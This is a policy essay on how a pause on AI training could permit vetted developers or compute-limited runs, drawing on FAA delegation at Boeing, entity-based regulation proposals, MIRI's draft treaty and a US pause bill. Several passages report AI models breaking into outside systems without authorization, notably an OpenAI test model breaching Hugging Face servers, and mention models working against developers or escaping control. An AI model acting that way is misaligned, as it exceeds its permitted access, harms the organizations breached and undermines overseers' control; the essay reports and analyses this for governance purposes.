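In December 2022, Congress made it easier to update medical devices. A manufacturer can now describe future changes to a device and how it will test them, and the FDA can approve that plan along with the device. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application. This gives companies some of the speed that precertification was meant to provide, but each plan covers only the device it was approved for, however good the company's reputation.

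### Delegated certification and the Boeing 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies each aircraft design before airlines can carry passengers in it, but it lacks the staff to check every detail, so it lets employees of approved manufacturers make many of the required findings on its behalf. At Boeing, these employees check their colleagues' work against federal standards while Boeing pays their salaries. The FAA decides which parts of the review to keep. The aircraft still needs approval, so this is less radical than precertification.

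The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. Its engines were larger than those of earlier 737s and sat farther forward, which changed how it handled. Boeing compensated with software called MCAS, which could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS relied on a single sensor to measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. False readings triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people.

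In one of several official inquiries that followed, the Transportation Department's inspector general found that the FAA had at first delegated 28 of the aircraft's 87 certification plans to Boeing. By November 2016, it had delegated 79 of 91. Delegation was meant to grow this way as the FAA became comfortable with Boeing's work.

Meanwhile, Boeing had made MCAS more powerful. An early version could move the horizontal part of the tail about 0.6 degrees at a time, and the final version could move it 2.5 degrees. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities, reported in October 2019 that the certification documents had not presented MCAS as a complete and integrated function. The FAA did not know enough about MCAS to judge whether Boeing's assessment was adequate.

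The House Transportation Committee's September 2020 final report found that some of the missing information had existed for years. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and considered the outcome catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would respond in about four seconds. Some employees who acted for the FAA knew about the test, but the committee found no evidence that they had told the agency. In a 2016 internal Boeing survey, 39 percent of respondents perceived undue pressure in this role.

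Not everyone blamed delegation. A committee of experts appointed by the transportation secretary concluded in January 2020 that the system was sound and that reviewing the MAX as an entirely new design would not necessarily have made it safer. It is hard to know whether FAA engineers would have caught the flaw, because they could have asked different questions but would have relied on much of the same information from Boeing. The inquiries' findings are a stronger argument against letting a company decide what to tell the regulator than against letting its employees do calculations.

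Congress kept delegation but tightened it in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. The FAA must now approve the individual employees who act for it and assign them advisers from its own staff. Manufacturers must disclose information about safety-critical systems, and the law penalizes supervisors who interfere with employees doing the FAA's work. The FAA may not delegate findings on critical design features until it has reviewed the assumptions about how pilots will react. Under this rule, an agency that had seen only Boeing's summary would have had to check the basis for Boeing's assumption that pilots would react within four seconds.

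The act also set up an expert panel to review safety culture at manufacturers with delegated powers. In February 2024, the panel reported a disconnect on safety between Boeing's senior managers and other employees. The FAA had already stopped Boeing from issuing the final airworthiness certificates for individual MAX and 787 aircraft. It returned part of that work in September 2025, with Boeing and the FAA issuing certificates in alternating weeks. Unlike C-TPAT, this arrangement gives the regulator a regular sample of its own certifications to compare with the company's.

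### Past conduct and the next product

A firm's past conduct somewhat predicts its future conduct. About 4 percent of all C-TPAT members had a security incident, but of the 480 that did, 160, or a third, had more than one. Some of the difference is because large firms move more cargo and so have more chances to get into trouble, but customs still has good reason to look more closely at a firm with a bad record.

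A firm's good record is weaker evidence when its next product is different or the record is short. Earlier 737s had flown safely for decades, but they did not have the MCAS software. Their record showed that Boeing could build a safe aircraft, and it may have made people too ready to accept an assumption about the new software that nobody had tested properly.

If each shipment has the same independent chance *p* of a serious fault, the chance of *n* shipments without one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A fault rate above 3 in 10,000 would produce 10,000 clean shipments in a row less than 5 percent of the time, so an importer with that record almost certainly has a lower rate. By the same test, a developer's 20 clean training runs rule out only fault rates above about 14 percent. Even that figure is generous to the developer, because it assumes the next run will be similar to the last 20, while the reason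 for a pause is that new models may do things their predecessors could not.

Both calculations also depend on someone noticing a fault. Customs officers can recognize heroin, and an aircraft crash leads to an investigation. An AI model might have a dangerous ability that its developer's tests missed, so a clean record could mean the training runs were safe or the tests were poor. Mistakes in AI training are harder to reverse, too. Regulators grounded the MAX around the world within days of the second crash, but they could not stop all use of a model after someone had stolen a copy of its parameters.

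A regulator could supervise AI developers more closely than C-TPAT supervised its members, because only a few companies train the most advanced models. C-TPAT had 157 staff for almost 11,000 members, or about 70 members per employee, while an AI regulator could keep a permanent team at each company. However, the FAA had an office devoted to Boeing and still did not learn about the simulator test.

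## What a trusted-developer status for AI training would require

Nobody seems to have published a full design for a status that would let vetted AI developers train during a pause. The closest thing is *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment think tank in which Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that laws on frontier AI should apply to large developers rather than to particular models or uses. They were writing about which companies should have duties, but their reasons also matter for deciding which should have permission to train, because they explain what a regulator can learn by examining a company that it can't learn from a training run.

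### Dangers that no single run reveals

Suppose a developer discovers a training method that produces a much more capable model from the same amount of computation. If it protects the method poorly, a foreign government could steal it and train powerful models of its own. A regulator that had reviewed every one of the developer's training runs would have found nothing wrong. Ball and Ramakrishnan give this kind of example and two others. In one, a developer fails to vet an employee who then sabotages its safety systems. In the other, a developer quietly abolishes the internal controls meant to guard against such people.

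Models that might each pass a review on their own can also be dangerous in combination. In another of their examples, a developer's best model can carry out complex tasks on its own but lacks dangerous knowledge about biological threats, while a much weaker model has some of that knowledge. Faults can also spread if a model works against its developer's intentions and the developer uses it to build new models or monitor computer security.

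Two events in 2026 resemble these examples. In October, federal agents arrested an OpenAI engineer and charged him with hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*. The charge is unproven, but no review of training runs could have uncovered such a device. During a test in July, an experimental OpenAI model broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others. OpenAI attributed the incident to an unusual combination of test conditions, the model's persistence and the interaction of several AI agents, according to a summary of its report in the business magazine Inc. Russia.

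Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers to banks and contrast both with drug companies. Once a pill has left the factory, its maker usually can't make it riskier, so regulators can approve drugs one at a time. A safe financial product can suddenly become risky if the bank's controls fail. They think a widely used AI system is more like the financial product, because people keep finding new ways around its safeguards and the developer has to keep monitoring it.

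Regulating the company also avoids having to define when a model is new. A law that requires a report on each new model needs that definition, which is awkward because developers constantly fine-tune and combine models. A law that applies to the company can instead require regular reports on major new capabilities in anything the company is training or using. The paper also expresses doubt that the amount of computation will remain a good guide to danger.

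### What changes when the status grants permission

As an example threshold, Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest covering any company that spent more than $1 billion on developing general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They estimate that the United States has five to ten frontier developers. They don't settle what these companies would have to do. The options they mention range from disclosure to something like the regulation of nuclear plants, with an operating license for each site and continuous inspections.

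This argument supports examining developers during a pause, whatever kind of permission they hold, much more strongly than it supports reviewing their runs less. If a company can suddenly become dangerous because its controls fail, a favorable assessment from last spring is weak evidence about a run that starts today. Ball and Ramakrishnan also value regulation largely for what the government would learn from it while the risks are poorly understood, and a status that waived review of later runs would give up some of that information. They want checks on models to continue as part of wider supervision of the company.

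A pause would weaken one objection to their proposal. They concede that a law covering only the biggest spenders would miss smaller developers if dangerous capabilities spread to cheaper models. Under a pause, a small developer without trusted status would not be allowed to train, if the pause covers runs of that size.

Ball and Ramakrishnan also consider whether a developer could escape the trigger by dividing its spending among subsidiaries. A group that spends $1.8 billion might set up two companies that spend $900 million each. Courts and regulators can already hold owners responsible for a sham company, treat several linked employers as one under labor law, and test for common control in banking. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect such tricks to be especially obvious in AI, because so few companies can credibly claim to be at the frontier.

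A subsidiary that wants to share its parent's permission has to look like part of the parent, whereas one that wants to avoid a duty has to look separate. A trusted developer might buy a struggling startup, or form a joint venture with a foreign partner, and claim that its status covers both. Tests of common control would help, but they might not be enough, because a trusted developer can control a joint venture whose other owner still sends engineers to learn its methods. The Boeing joint venture in China raised a similar worry in the Validated End-User program.

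### Who would apply, and what they would have to show

A regulator could assemble a trusted-developer status from parts of other proposals, most of which were written to impose duties. The outline below cites the source of each borrowed part and marks the rest as illustrative.

Under one possible rule, the whole corporate group would apply for the status and name the companies and data centers involved in its training. Approving a single secure site would offer little protection if the rest of the group were careless, because a developer can copy a model to another building within hours and its researchers know its methods wherever they work. Single-site approval works fairly well for chip factories because their machines stay in place. The regulator would still need the list of sites, because developers often rent computing power in buildings that someone else controls.

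*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes a federal law that would apply only to developers that have started or completed a training run of at least 10²⁶ FLOP and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. These thresholds are a sensible way to exempt small companies from a legal duty. As an entry requirement for trusted status, however, they would shut out all newcomers, because the pause would forbid the large run they would need to qualify. An applicant should therefore be able to qualify based on its controls before it has trained anything large.

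*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) recommends that a treaty require security and governance audits of any developer that trains above a computation threshold. Other high-risk industries already have such audits, and the paper suggests that accredited private firms could carry out the audits of AI developers. Auditors could use the same checks to decide who qualifies for trusted status.

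The security audit would cover who can copy a model's parameters and how fast data can leave the building, which the AI Diffusion Rule tried to limit. Ball and Ramakrishnan's example of the stolen method suggests it should also cover who can read about unpublished research. OpenAI might have had trouble with this part. NDTV reports that, according to five people familiar with OpenAI's practices, anyone with access to its code could see the technical details of many projects. OpenAI says it invests heavily in security, and in August it reportedly moved a quarter of its production engineers to its security infrastructure.

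For governance, ARI would require each developer to name an officer responsible for its safety framework, a document that explains how the company tests for dangers and which results would make it stop. Ball and Ramakrishnan mention a chief risk officer who reports directly to the board. A company can meet both requirements without changing how it works. Scholefield and colleagues point to the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors review a nuclear plant's documents and interview its staff about their attitudes to safety.

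Interviews would work only if employees felt free to talk. In a 2024 open letter, current and former staff of leading AI companies wrote that confidentiality agreements and fear of retaliation discouraged them from making risks public, according to the Hungarian news site Portfolio's *Saját fejlesztőik is aggódnak az új AI-modellek miatt* (2026). Trusted status could, for example, require an applicant to release its employees from such agreements whenever they speak to the regulator.

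Applicants would also have to admit evaluators. Scholefield and colleagues want government evaluators to test models at intervals during development, with access to the models' inner workings as well as their answers. ARI would add a permanent oversight team, modeled on the Federal Reserve's supervision of the largest banks. OpenAI's pilot program for outside researchers would fall short of this. Inc. Russia reports that Apollo Research, one of the groups involved, can study only models and training periods agreed in advance, and that OpenAI can withhold some material.

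### What the status would cover, and for how long

Validated End-User status covered only listed goods, and a trusted developer would need a similar list of permitted runs. The list might, for example, allow further training of models that government evaluators have already tested, and new runs that use no more compute than the largest of those models did. A developer whose largest tested model took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP could then start another run of that size without an individual license, but would need one for a run of 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The developer would also log every run before starting it, so that examiners could pick some to check.

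The conditions should also cover how a developer uses its models internally. ARI treats internal use as deployment, because a model can reach a dangerous level of capability before anyone outside the company has access to it. Without this condition, a developer could keep every training run within the limits and then use the resulting models to run its own research.

A term of one year, again illustrative, seems about as long as a regulator could justify. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that OpenAI's small o3-mini model matched the full-sized o1 in mathematics and coding only a few months after o1's release. If a regulator had approved a company based on what its small models could do, that assessment would soon have been out of date. Annual renewal makes planning harder, as it does for the Korean chip factories in China, but the regulator could reduce the uncertainty by deciding on renewal well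 before the term ends.

Some events should suspend the status automatically, such as the theft of a model's parameters, a change of ownership, a refusal to admit evaluators or the concealment of a serious incident. Less clear cases would begin with an examination, which under ARI's plan could follow an incident report or a whistleblower complaint. Suspension should not stop all training, because the company may need to train a model to repair it. The regulator could block new models while considering licenses for individual repairs.

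### The incidents of 2026 as a test of trust

If Congress had paused AI training at the end of 2026 and reserved trusted status for developers whose models had caused no serious security incident in the past year, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta would not have qualified. All four had disclosed that their models had entered outside computer systems without authorization.

In July, Mousicos (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic Reveal Their Models Breached Organizations* that Anthropic's models had breached three organizations. By September, OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents, according to Mills (2026) in *Scoop*. On November 16, California's attorney general filed a suit against OpenAI that mentions at least 80 incidents. According to Inc. Russia, OpenAI denies that it systematically neglected safety and says the suit singles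 it out for a problem that all large developers share.

These numbers mix confirmed breaches, a plaintiff's allegations and events that the companies are still investigating, so they do not show which developer is safest. To compare developers fairly, a regulator would need a common definition of an incident and a count of the tests each company ran. Suppose one developer runs 10,000 tests and finds three breaches, a rate of 0.03 percent, while another runs 100 tests and finds none. The second has the cleaner record, but 100 tests are too few to rule out a breach rate of almost 3 percent.

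The incidents also may not have been independent. Ofonagoro (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta AI Breaches Shared the Same Testing Vendor*, reported that the cases at three of the companies involved the same testing vendor. If the vendor was partly at fault, the incidents are weaker evidence of how careful each developer was, and they suggest that the regulator should vet important contractors along with the developer.

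A harder problem is that a clean-record rule discourages companies from looking for their own breaches. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that if a law applied only to models with dangerous properties, developers would have a reason not to investigate or disclose those properties. A clean-record rule creates the same incentive, because a company that searched its logs and reported a breach would lose the status it would have kept by not searching.

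The regulator could instead judge how each company responded. OpenAI, for example, can point to its technical report on the Hugging Face incident, closer monitoring of its agents and a round-the-clock response system. Under this looser test, all four companies might have qualified, depending on how officials judged the speed and honesty of their disclosures. Neither rule would have done much to separate careful developers from careless ones, since the strict rule would have excluded all four companies and the looser one might have admitted them all. An incident record is probably more useful for deciding whether a company keeps the status than whether it gets it, with a heavy penalty for concealing incidents.

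A legislature worried enough to impose a pause might still reasonably exclude every developer because none had yet earned this much trust. Safety repairs could then continue under individual licenses or an authorization for a class of training runs.

### Promises that developers can rewrite

Vetting would rely heavily on developers' own safety policies. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* claims that in the past two years all three leading developers have retreated from their safety commitments or found ways around them. The article does not list the cases, and ARI is campaigning for binding standards. A developer can also have good reasons to revise a policy, such as finding that a test measures the wrong thing.

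Portfolio reports that two former OpenAI researchers, William Saunders and Daniel Kokotajlo, wrote to California policymakers in August 2024, alleging that OpenAI had deployed GPT-4 in India in violation of its internal safety procedures. There is also some evidence of restraint. Anthropic says it recently delayed the main training run of one model to strengthen safety, and OpenAI says its new safety requirements may slow releases. Outsiders can't easily check either company's claim.

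After a regulator approves a company's policy for trusted status, the company might weaken it. BIS dealt with a similar problem by treating everything in a Validated End-User application as a continuing statement of fact. An AI regulator could go further and make the developer's commitments conditions of its status, so that weakening one without approval would be a violation. As a related safeguard, ARI's plan would have the government set minimum standards for all frameworks and bar it from later accepting a lower margin of safety.

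### Official discretion and the suspension of June 2026

A developer also has to be able to trust the officials who decide its status, as Anthropic's experience in 2026 shows. The Trump administration banned the company from the Pentagon in February, according to CNA. In March the defense secretary labeled it a supply chain risk, a term the government generally reserves for companies with links to foreign adversaries. News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026) reports that Anthropic challenged the label in two courts. An appeals court refused to pause it, but a federal judge in the other case did.

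On June 12, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed an export license before giving any foreign national access to its most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the department's letter gave no specific details of the security concern. To be sure of complying, the company switched off both models for all its customers.

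Anthropic believed officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. It had seen a demonstration and considered the results minor because other public models could find the same software flaws. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, traces the warning to a researcher at Amazon, whose chief executive passed it on.

The Commerce Department acted through an "is informed" letter, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*. Such a letter lets BIS impose a license requirement on one company without first writing a rule for the whole industry. Two weeks later, Commerce allowed a list of "trusted partners" to use Mythos 5 without a license. On June 30, after 18 days, it withdrew the controls on both models.

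None of this proves that the June order was connected to the earlier dispute. Officials may have been sincerely worried about the models, and Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding. But the letter's lack of detail made it hard for anyone outside the government to judge officials' motives. ARI argues that the order, along with a request that OpenAI hold back its GPT-5.6 model, amounted to a de facto licensing scheme.

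Trusted-developer status would give officials more power than they used in June, when their order restricted access to two finished models. Losing the status could stop most new training at a company, and being refused it could be just as damaging. Under the voting rules of the Validated End-User program, the Defense Department alone could have kept Anthropic out.

ARI would let senior officials halt a dangerous activity immediately, but the order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. The June letter arrived at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon, so under this rule the government would have had until late Monday afternoon to go to court. The order would have stayed in force while the judge considered the request, up to a fixed limit. To uphold the order, the judge would have needed substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm.

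Anthropic, which has an obvious interest in making suspensions difficult, has drafted a more restrictive bill. According to CNA, only the Commerce Department could seek to suspend a model, and a federal judge in Washington would decide. The risk would have to be foreseeable and imminent, and involve more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. It would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

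Neither standard quite suits a pause. Both assume that a company may train until the government shows a reason to stop it. But a trusted developer is asking for an exception to a ban, so it is fair to expect it to show that it still deserves one. One possible compromise would let the regulator suspend the status immediately but require it to give written reasons within 72 hours. A court, which could review classified evidence in private, would then decide whether the facts met the published criteria, without requiring proof of an imminent disaster. Officials could still act quickly on a warning like Amazon's, but they would have to connect it to a rule that existed before the dispute.

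### A single permitted developer

In the most extreme form of trusted status, a single institution holds it. The proposed Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC) would be an international body with the sole right to develop models above a set size. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI with roughly human abilities across a wide range of tasks.) In one version of the proposal, described by Scholefield and colleagues, the threshold is 10²⁴ FLOP. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about nine times that much computation, so companies could no longer do it themselves.

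Tolga Bilge's draft treaty would create a Joint AI Safety Laboratory with the sole right to train models above 10²³ FLOP. It would unconditionally prohibit models above 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, even for the laboratory. Duncan Cass-Beggs and co-authors would set the limits by level of risk instead. An international laboratory would develop models above a "tolerable" level of risk, and nobody could develop models above an "unacceptable" level until adequate safety measures existed.

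A single developer would spare officials from choosing among rival companies, and it would have no competitor to race against in the countries that joined. Governments could also write its rules from the start instead of depending on a company's promises.

A new consortium would still be hard to vet. It would have no incident record, and it would probably hire researchers from the companies whose models caused the incidents of 2026. Evaluators would have no other developer of similar models to compare it with. Governments that relied on it for all their most advanced AI might also be reluctant to suspend it after an accident.

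Scholefield and colleagues reject such an exemption. They propose a Conditional AI Safety Treaty, under which government safety institutes would test every model above a computation threshold, and member states would halt any that posed an unacceptable risk. Ideally, the treaty would apply to public and private developers, and to military and civilian models. They write that, unlike some other proposals, theirs has no exemption for an international research institute. *New AI safety treaty paper out!*, a summary from Existential Risk Observatory, where two of them work, repeats this position.

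They recommend this without explaining why, but it fits the rest of their plan. A careful institute should be able to pass the same tests as anyone else, and an exemption would matter most when it could not pass them. The treaty's security and governance audits closely resemble the entry criteria for a trusted developer, but a developer that passed the audits would still have to submit each model above the threshold for testing.

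## Permitting training runs by the amount of computation

A limit on computation applies equally to careful and careless developers. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to halt work toward AI far smarter than people, has drafted an international agreement that relies on such limits. The pause bill in the US Congress also sets a limit, but a much higher one.

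### Three sizes of training run

MIRI's limits appear in *Article IV*, a draft on the website for the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Anyone may conduct a run below 10²² FLOP without reporting it. For a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the developer's government must report it in advance to a new international agency, the ISIA, which can refuse permission. The draft forbids runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and post-training runs above 10²³ FLOP.

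The smallest runs form a simple run class, since size is the only criterion and developers don't have to apply. The middle band works more like individual licensing, because the agency can examine each run. Any developer can use either route.

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, MIRI's longer account of the agreement, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) explain that the limits are so low because nobody knows how large a run has to be to produce a dangerous model, and they consider a limit that is too high much worse than one that is too low. They also point out that many models near the frontier in 2025 were trained with only slightly more than 10²⁴ FLOP. They put DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, at about 4 × 10²⁴ and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B at about 5 × 10²⁴.

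Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, could perform 10²² FLOP in about 18 days at 40 percent of their top speed. They would need almost five years to perform 10²⁴ FLOP. The draft lets people keep up to 16 such chips outside monitored buildings, so a small laboratory could do a fair amount of training in private but could not easily reach the upper limit.

The ceiling is presumably lower for post-training because post-training starts with a model that already has most of its abilities. To correct a fault in a model with 100 billion parameters, a developer might train it on a billion tokens of examples, which takes about 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP. That is far below 10²², so the developer could start right away. But someone who wanted to make the same model better at designing viruses could use up to 16 billion tokens without reporting anything, because only the amount of computation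 matters at this level.

### From the report to a stop order

Suppose a university in Toronto expects to need 7 × 10²³ FLOP to train a language model. Before the run began, the Canadian government would have to send the ISIA all the training code and an estimate of the total computation. It would also have to give the agency's staff supervised access to all the data, with a log of who looked at what and protection against copying. The agency could ask for any other documents it wanted. If its staff could not see enough of the data, it could refuse the run for that reason alone.

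The agency would have 30 days to respond, and silence would count as approval. It could extend this deadline by giving notice, and the draft does not limit these extensions. Canada could appeal an excessive delay to the agency's director or to the Executive Council, the political body that governs the agreement.

This default helps developers if the agency is short of staff, but it is a poor safeguard because a run could go ahead even if nobody had opened the file. An agency that wanted to obstruct training could still do so just by sending repeated extension notices. An appeal would help only if the director or the council had time to consider it.

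Engineers often change a run partway through, for example by reducing the size of each adjustment to the model when training becomes unstable. The agency would therefore approve a set of small modifications in advance, and Canada would report each one that the university made. The agency could also monitor the run and ask for the finished model and for checkpoints, which are copies of the parameters saved at intervals. Its staff could test a checkpoint from halfway through the run for dangerous abilities before the model became any stronger.

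If monitoring revealed worrisome abilities or behavior, the agency could pause that run or a whole class of runs until it considered it safe to continue. A discovery during a run in Toronto could therefore halt another company's run in Osaka that used the same method. Article IV does not define "worrisome" or set a deadline for lifting a pause, so a developer might have little idea how to satisfy the agency.

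A developer's training code is among its most valuable secrets, and the draft requires the agency to keep it secure. The agency could share information about a declared run only if it decided that the run violated the agreement. It would then have to give every member government enough information to judge the violation, possibly including the governments of countries where the developer's rivals are based.

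A government that discovered a run above the limits would have to report and halt it, and the run could resume only with the agency's approval. The provision for resuming is slightly odd, since the same article bans such runs outright. It may be meant for runs that fit one of the agreement's exceptions, such as the one for medical technology, or for developers who cross a limit by accident.

Scher and colleagues use the same limits of 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, which they call the Monitored Threshold and the Strict Threshold. They summarize the procedure as requiring authorities to approve and monitor runs in the middle band, without mentioning approval by silence. They also want inspectors to check that these runs use only approved methods, for example from a list, because an unfamiliar algorithm would suggest that someone had been doing forbidden research. The If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies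 version of the article requires developers to submit their code but contains no list of methods. Such a list would allow far fewer runs in the middle band, since Toronto could lose permission by using a new technique even if its run was well below 10²⁴ FLOP.

### The limit in the American bill

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a House bill, would apply to larger models. According to The Standard, it generally defines an advanced AI system as one whose training took at least 10²⁵ integer or floating-point operations, and the secretary of a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would adjust the figure every year. Developers can do some of the training arithmetic with integers, which a limit on floating-point operations alone might not cover.

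The pause could not end until the department was fully staffed, so a shortage of experts would prolong it, whereas a shortage would have the opposite effect under MIRI's draft. Developers also could not release covered systems that they had already finished.

A system trained below 10²⁵ could still be illegal. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that the bill would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics," such as the ability to deceive people, modify their own functions or help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. A developer can calculate a run's size in advance, but it can't be sure whether the model will learn to deceive people until after training. Language models can already produce convincing lies, so much would depend on how the department interpreted the bill's wording.

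The bill would require two permissions, one for the company and one for each model, which would apparently apply once the pause ended. Tom's Guide reports that a company could lose its authorization to operate. Wilkins (2026), in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*, describes credentials for AI laboratories, which would have to open all their digital and physical infrastructure to the secretary. Roll Call reports that companies would also have to submit plans for individual models before developing them.

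None of these accounts suggests that an authorized company would get lighter review of its models. The bill would therefore require vetting of the company in addition to licensing, whereas trusted-developer status would replace some of the licensing with vetting.

The bill's exemptions are less clear. Greg Casar, its House sponsor, said it would not pause all AI systems and spoke hopefully about medical breakthroughs. He may only have meant that medical models below 10²⁵ operations could continue. Neither Roll Call nor The Standard mentions an exemption for larger medical models or for safety repairs. According to the summary by Sanders and Casar, the new department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, so it would presumably need a way to permit the training involved.

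### Working out the size of a run

As a formula, the rule of thumb for language models is:

operations = 6 × parameters × training tokens

When the model predicts a token, it uses each parameter in roughly one multiplication and one addition, or two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as much arithmetic, or four more operations per parameter. The table applies the formula to four models, the last three of which are about the size of models that Meta released in its Llama 3 series in 2024.

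| Parameters | Training tokens | Operations | MIRI's draft agreement | The pause in the American bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²¹ | Allowed without a report | Below the line |
| 8 billion | 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10²³ | Report and review | Below the line |
| 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | Forbidden | Below the line |
| 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Forbidden | Covered |

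The model with 70 billion parameters is more than six times over MIRI's limit but would be ordinary under the American bill. The same goes for DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B. An American company could keep producing models of that size throughout the pause, without vetting or a review of its data, provided the models did not fall under the bill's other bans.

Neither instrument caps the number of parameters. A developer could stay within MIRI's limit by training the larger model on 2.4 trillion tokens instead of 15 trillion, or by training the model with 8 billion parameters on almost 21 trillion. It would choose whichever combination gave the most useful model, so the average model trained at the limit would probably become more capable as developers learned to use the permitted computation well.

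The formula can greatly overestimate computation if it counts every parameter in a model that uses only some of them for each token. DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion of them for each token. DeepSeek trained the underlying model on 14.8 trillion tokens. Using 37 billion parameters gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, fairly close to the estimate from Scher and colleagues. Using all 671 billion gives 6 × 10²⁵, which would put the model well above the threshold in the American bill. The smaller number is correct because the unused parameters require no arithmetic.

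A regulator could also estimate a run's computation from the number of chips and how long they ran. A thousand H100s running at full speed for 30 days would perform about 2.6 × 10²⁴ operations, but in practice chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for each other. At 30 percent of full speed, the total is 7.8 × 10²³, which MIRI's draft would allow after review. At 50 percent it is 1.3 × 10²⁴, which the draft would forbid. A developer and a regulator who agree on the number of chips and the dates could therefore still disagree about whether the run was legal.

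A workable law would need to say whether repeated calculations count, because even an exact log of the chips' work would not settle that. To save memory, training software often discards intermediate results and calculates them again when it needs them. This can raise the count from six operations per parameter per token to about eight without making the model any better. A model with 8 billion parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens would take 9.6 × 10²³ operations by the usual formula, but 1.28 × 10²⁴ if the repeated work counted.

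### Which operations belong to the run

Article IV sets its limits in FLOP but does not itself specify which operations count toward them. Restarts are probably the easiest case. Engineers might spend 7 × 10²³ FLOP before discovering that a fault spoiled everything after 3 × 10²³, then return to a checkpoint from that point and finish the run at 9 × 10²³. The final model reflects 9 × 10²³ FLOP of training, but the chips have performed 1.3 × 10²⁴. Counting the discarded work seems unfair to a developer who had bad luck, but excluding it would let developers run several versions of the later stages, keep the best and report the others as failures.

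Synthetic data, which is text that one model writes for another to learn from, moves much of the computation out of the training run. If a model with 400 billion parameters writes 3 trillion tokens, the writing takes about 2.4 × 10²⁴ operations, because producing text takes two operations per parameter per token. Training a model with 8 billion parameters on that text takes 1.4 × 10²³. The training alone falls well within MIRI's middle band, but the training and writing together take more than twice the band's upper limit.

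There are reasonable arguments for not counting the computation a model uses to write training text. If ten developers used the same text, each would have to count all the computation used to produce it, or they would need some way to divide it. A developer that collected text from the web might not know which parts a model had written. But leaving this computation out would let the owner of a large existing model pass on some of its abilities to smaller ones while counting only a fraction of the computation involved. A limit on computation alone would not easily prevent this, so a reviewer would need to ask where the data came from.

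In reinforcement learning, generating text and training on it are part of the same process. A model with 100 billion parameters might make 64 million attempts at a set of programming tasks, each 10,000 tokens long. Generating the attempts takes 1.28 × 10²³ operations. If the developer then trains the model on the best eighth of them, the training takes another 4.8 × 10²². The training alone is under the 10²³ limit on post-training, but the total of 1.76 × 10²³ exceeds it. Counting both seems right, since the model would learn nothing without the attempts. The total still excludes the operations that ordinary computers perform to test the programs.

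Continual learning, in which a model keeps training while people use it, makes it unclear when a run ends. An assistant that learned from its users every night might use 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP for each update. MIRI's draft would not require review of a single night's update, but a year of updates would total about 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP, more than the draft allows for one post-training run. A law could treat all updates within 12 months as one run, which would also catch developers who split a run to stay below the limit.

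The American bill's definition, as The Standard describes it, refers to the computation used to train a system. If that means the total over the system's life, the bill would handle continual learning more cleanly, though its threshold is so high that this would make little difference. An assistant that began with 7.2 × 10²³ operations and learned at this pace would take more than 80 years to reach 10²⁵, whereas it would reach a lifetime limit of 10²⁴ in about two and a half years.

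Both limits exclude the computation a finished model uses to answer questions. A model that works on a problem for a million tokens uses at least a thousand times as much computation as one that answers in a thousand tokens, and often does much better. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their plan may rely too heavily on large training runs remaining necessary, and cite OpenAI's o-series of reasoning models as an early sign of change. They focused on training because controlling how people use existing models would be more invasive, and they think controlling training would probably be enough if governments acted soon.

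A defender of training limits could reasonably add that new models have to learn to make good use of long answers, and that this learning counts as training. This argument is much weaker for models that developers finished before the pause, which already have the skill and could become more useful if their owners simply bought more chips to run them.

### How better methods erode the limits

Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computation, such as improving their algorithms and choosing better data. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. If so, the tenfold difference between the two instruments amounts to only about two years of progress. After that time, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP will match what a run at the American bill's current threshold of 10²⁵ can do today.

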